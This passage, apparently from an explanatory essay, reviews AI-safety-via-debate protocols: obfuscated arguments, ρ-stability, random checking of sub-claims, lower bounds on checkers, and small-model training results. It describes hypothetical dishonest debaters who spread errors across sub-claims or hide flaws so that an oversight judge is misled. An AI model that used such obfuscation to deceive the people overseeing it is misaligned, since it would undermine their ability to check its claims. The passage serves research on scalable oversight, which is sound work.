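This works only if Bob cannot spread his error across so many sub-claims that each estimate is nearly right. Suppose Alice's claim requires 100 sub-claims to be true, and they all are. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates imply that her claim is certainly false, yet he gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument with one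 false sub-claim in 100. Rules that rewarded Alice for the sound argument would therefore also reward her for the obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise completeness only for stable decompositions. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged. For the 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100. Soundness does not require stability, so if Alice has only an unstable argument, the rules err on the side of rejecting it.

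The first version of the main theorem, published in 2025, was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

Even after the correction, soundness holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may do well on a particular question by luck. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him, because the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers. The proof's upper bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, and for ten sub-claims it includes a factor of about a billion.

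Bob must also know what Alice knows. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or very similar models, and that Bob might have no defence against a stronger Alice.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because she wanted rules that could distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones instead of just rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

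### Checking a random part of a robust argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules that rely on the same idea:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn her conclusion. If they could do so too easily, she loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he has calculated, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
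4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. He only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion.

Suppose both sides agree to accept a claim if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she cites, and his chance of picking a bad one is at least

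(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

A bare majority is much harder for him to disprove. In the earlier example of 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn Alice's majority, but one random check has only a 2% chance of finding it.

The symbol ρ now measures the sensitivity of Alice's argument. Bob can spread his random checks so that any set of errors large enough to overturn her conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing the sub-claim he picks, and ρ is the smallest number for which this is possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that it is the same number as the one in their definition of stability. For a large literature decided by majority, it depends on how large a majority Alice claims:

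| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Chance that one check catches a false claim | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 4 |
| 60% | 17% | 6 |
| 55% | 9% | 11 |
| 50 of 99 | 2% | 50 |

These chances fit the earlier formula for how much an unanswered argument proves. If checks never raise false alarms, one successful check multiplies the odds that the two-thirds claim is true by 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.3. Sixteen successful checks multiply them by about 100.

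Bob doesn't always check every sub-claim with the same probability. Suppose the conclusion holds only if a majority of the papers support it and the measuring method they all share is valid. If Alice again cites two thirds of the papers, Bob should check the method one time in five and a random cited paper the other four times. If the method is bad, he has a 1/5 chance of checking it. If the majority claim is false, his chance of picking a bad paper is 4/5 × 1/4, which is also 1/5. Sensitivity therefore rises from 4 to 5.

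If a single paper is too complicated for the judge, Alice splits that sub-claim again. At each split, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false sub-claim. After d levels, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can recognise, so the debaters need to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times to catch a lie. Checking everything would take q^d checks if each claim had q sub-claims. With 99 sub-claims per claim, three levels and a sensitivity ρ of 4, q^d is 970,299 and ρ^d is 64. About 300 debates would then give Bob a 99% chance of catching Alice.

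The rules don't help in the logic example, where each of Alice's claims rests on two sub-claims that must both be true, so ρ = 2. After ten levels, ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of her tree. The same 300 debates would give Bob only a 25% chance of catching her.

No single step in the logic example looks fragile. A claim that rests on two others has the same sensitivity as a claim that an entire literature supports unanimously, so every step would satisfy a modest limit on ρ. Alice's argument becomes fragile because she stacks ten such steps, so the judge has to consider the argument's depth as well as its sensitivity at each level.

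Li and colleagues' guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, although both sets of rules work for the same class of problems. Their soundness guarantee applies to every question, not just on average, provided the debaters repeat the debate often enough. Following the rules honestly is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob may have to adapt to the particular way Alice lies.

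Some correct arguments still lose. If Alice says that each of 500 clauses in a contract is harmless, her sensitivity is 500, and a judge who allows a maximum of 4 will reject the contract even if she is right. Alice could split the clauses into small groups to stay under the limit, but Bob would then need about as many debates as there are clauses, whereas under the 2023 rules he could read all the clauses himself.

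### A limit on any such rules

Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's whole tree and can question her without limit. The checker can find out whether a claim at the bottom is true only by asking for a human judgement.

The tree's 1,024 claims could all be true, or one could be false. Alice says the same things in both cases, and the checker gets the same answers until he asks about the false claim, so he can't tell the cases apart before then. Whatever method he uses, the false claim could be somewhere that m questions would find it with probability at most m/1,024. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, he needs at least 922 questions.

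In general, a checker whose probability of error is at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions. This matches the number of questions required by Li and colleagues' own rules, apart from constants and a modest factor for extra certainty. The proof assumes that the human judgements are always correct and that Bob is honest, so the limit reflects only the difficulty of finding the flaw, not the effect of rhetoric.

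The proof treats human judgement as a black box that the checker can learn about only by asking questions. It also assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Computer scientists can verify some enormous computations with very few checks by using the code that defines them. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in this way, but they hope someone will find a weaker assumption that helps.

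Bob may also know more than this checker does. In the debate about counting primes, he can tell which half of the range contains the error without searching. The limit still holds in a sense, because any questions he had to ask to gain that knowledge count towards it. Barnes hopes for rules that could show when debaters have such knowledge, so that a judge could trust their long and fragile arguments, but none of the three protocols does this.

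### From theorems to trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models judging. They penalised the estimator for inaccurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model and later tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

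The training mostly failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed from the original model. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the sub-claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support. The estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not train models to be honest in practice, but they do not regard their results as refuting the protocol. They used small models and shallow debates, did not include arguments with hidden flaws, and did not measure obfuscation. They also published a month before the correction to the main theorem. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the rules stop obfuscated arguments. It does illustrate a gap in the theory, since proving that a good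 estimator exists does not guarantee that training will produce one.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. Most theoretical work on debate assumes that AI systems will surpass people mainly in computing power, but they think the advantage is more likely to come from facts the systems have learned about the world. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general form of this problem may be too hard for any computer, and AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins are like.

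That description fits human experts too. Wichmann knew more than the television audience, but not because he could calculate faster. If Lechner and colleagues are right, it becomes harder for Alice to lay out her case as a tree of sub-claims, as the rules require. An AI system might learn something from a vast number of examples and have no stable argument for it, as Barnes and Christiano feared.

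Lechner and colleagues then study debaters who do not know what will convince the judge and have to learn it from her verdicts. In a case they construct, two opposed debaters who each play well by the standards of the contest can give wrong answers in half of all rounds. Two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, because Bob would choose his objections to help them learn rather than to win. The case is artificial, so it shows that competition can slow learning but not that it usually does.

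They also find that a few bad verdicts can cause many mistakes. If cooperating debaters would make at most ten mistakes on a problem with a perfect judge, then with a judge who sometimes errs, their mistakes can grow in proportion to ten times the number of bad verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each bad label eventually causes only about one extra mistake.

None of the three protocols makes the judge harder to mislead about the one claim she has to assess, so a debater who can make a simple falsehood sound true can still win. If such wins also distort what the debaters learn, even a few could undo much of the benefit of rules against obfuscation.

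### Can a novice distrust fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues write that "one should be very suspicious" of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if a few of them changed. A novice listening to two experts argue could use this as a rule of thumb without knowing whether any of their points is true. She would ask how many of an expert's points could be wrong before the conclusion failed, and distrust any argument that would fail because of one error.

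This rule would have favoured Wichmann on German television. Köhler's argument about smokers was short, and it fails if nitrogen oxides cause harm slowly or mainly affect people who are already ill. The German Society for Pneumology had drawn on about 400 papers, and its conclusion could still hold if many of them were wrong.

Köhler, however, complained that the papers all made the same mistake. If every study had confused correlation with cause, that one error would invalidate all 400. The literature whose papers share a measuring method has the same problem, and Bob could allow for the method in his calculation only because he knew that the papers depended on it. A novice who counts papers will overestimate how robust the case is unless she knows what they have in common, and knowing this usually takes expertise. Brown-Cohen and Irving raise the same difficulty for AI debate. They rely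 on independent evidence to make arguments stable, and they ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

Public disputes also lack an agreed way of combining the evidence, which Li and colleagues assume. Their debaters accept in advance that, for example, a majority of papers will settle the question. Wichmann and Köhler had no such agreement. One scientist may count every study equally, while another trusts a single large trial over 50 small surveys. The same evidence is robust if every study counts equally but fragile if one trial can outweigh the rest, and a novice is poorly placed to choose between these views.

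A skilled speaker can exploit this uncertainty. Someone with a weak case can list a dozen supporting points without mentioning that they all come from one source, while a critic of a strong case can pretend that it all depends on one weak point. When climate contrarians allege that scientists manipulated the temperature record, listeners may assume that the rest of the evidence for climate change depends on that record. The rule was meant to protect the novice from obfuscation, but applying it exposes her to rhetoric again.

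A novice who applies the rule correctly will still reject some true conclusions. Predicting an eclipse more than a century ahead takes a long calculation that a single error could ruin, and most mathematical proofs fail if one step is wrong. Barnes pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excluded every argument of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. A novice can likewise trust a fragile argument if a machine has checked it, or if she can wait to see whether its prediction comes true.

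Honest experts can also help the judge by giving more robust arguments. Barnes now thinks that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the debate about the two water pipes, for instance, an honest debater might have supported the point about perpetual motion by describing an experiment with a real tank.

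The rule is probably more useful to a novice as a source of evidence about the speaker than as a reason to reject an argument outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts who are right have to use a fragile argument in 30% of disputes, and that experts who are wrong use one in 90%. A fragile argument then divides the odds that the speaker is right by three. A novice who was 50% confident in the speaker should drop to 25%, and other evidence, such as the speaker's track record, could still change her mind.

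Those percentages differ between subjects. In mathematics, nearly all correct arguments are fragile, so the novice can infer almost nothing from fragility about who is right. In medicine, researchers can often repeat a study in a different way, so a case that depends on one result is more suspicious. The novice needs to know what good arguments in the subject usually look like to judge how suspicious to be, and she would learn that mostly by studying the subject.
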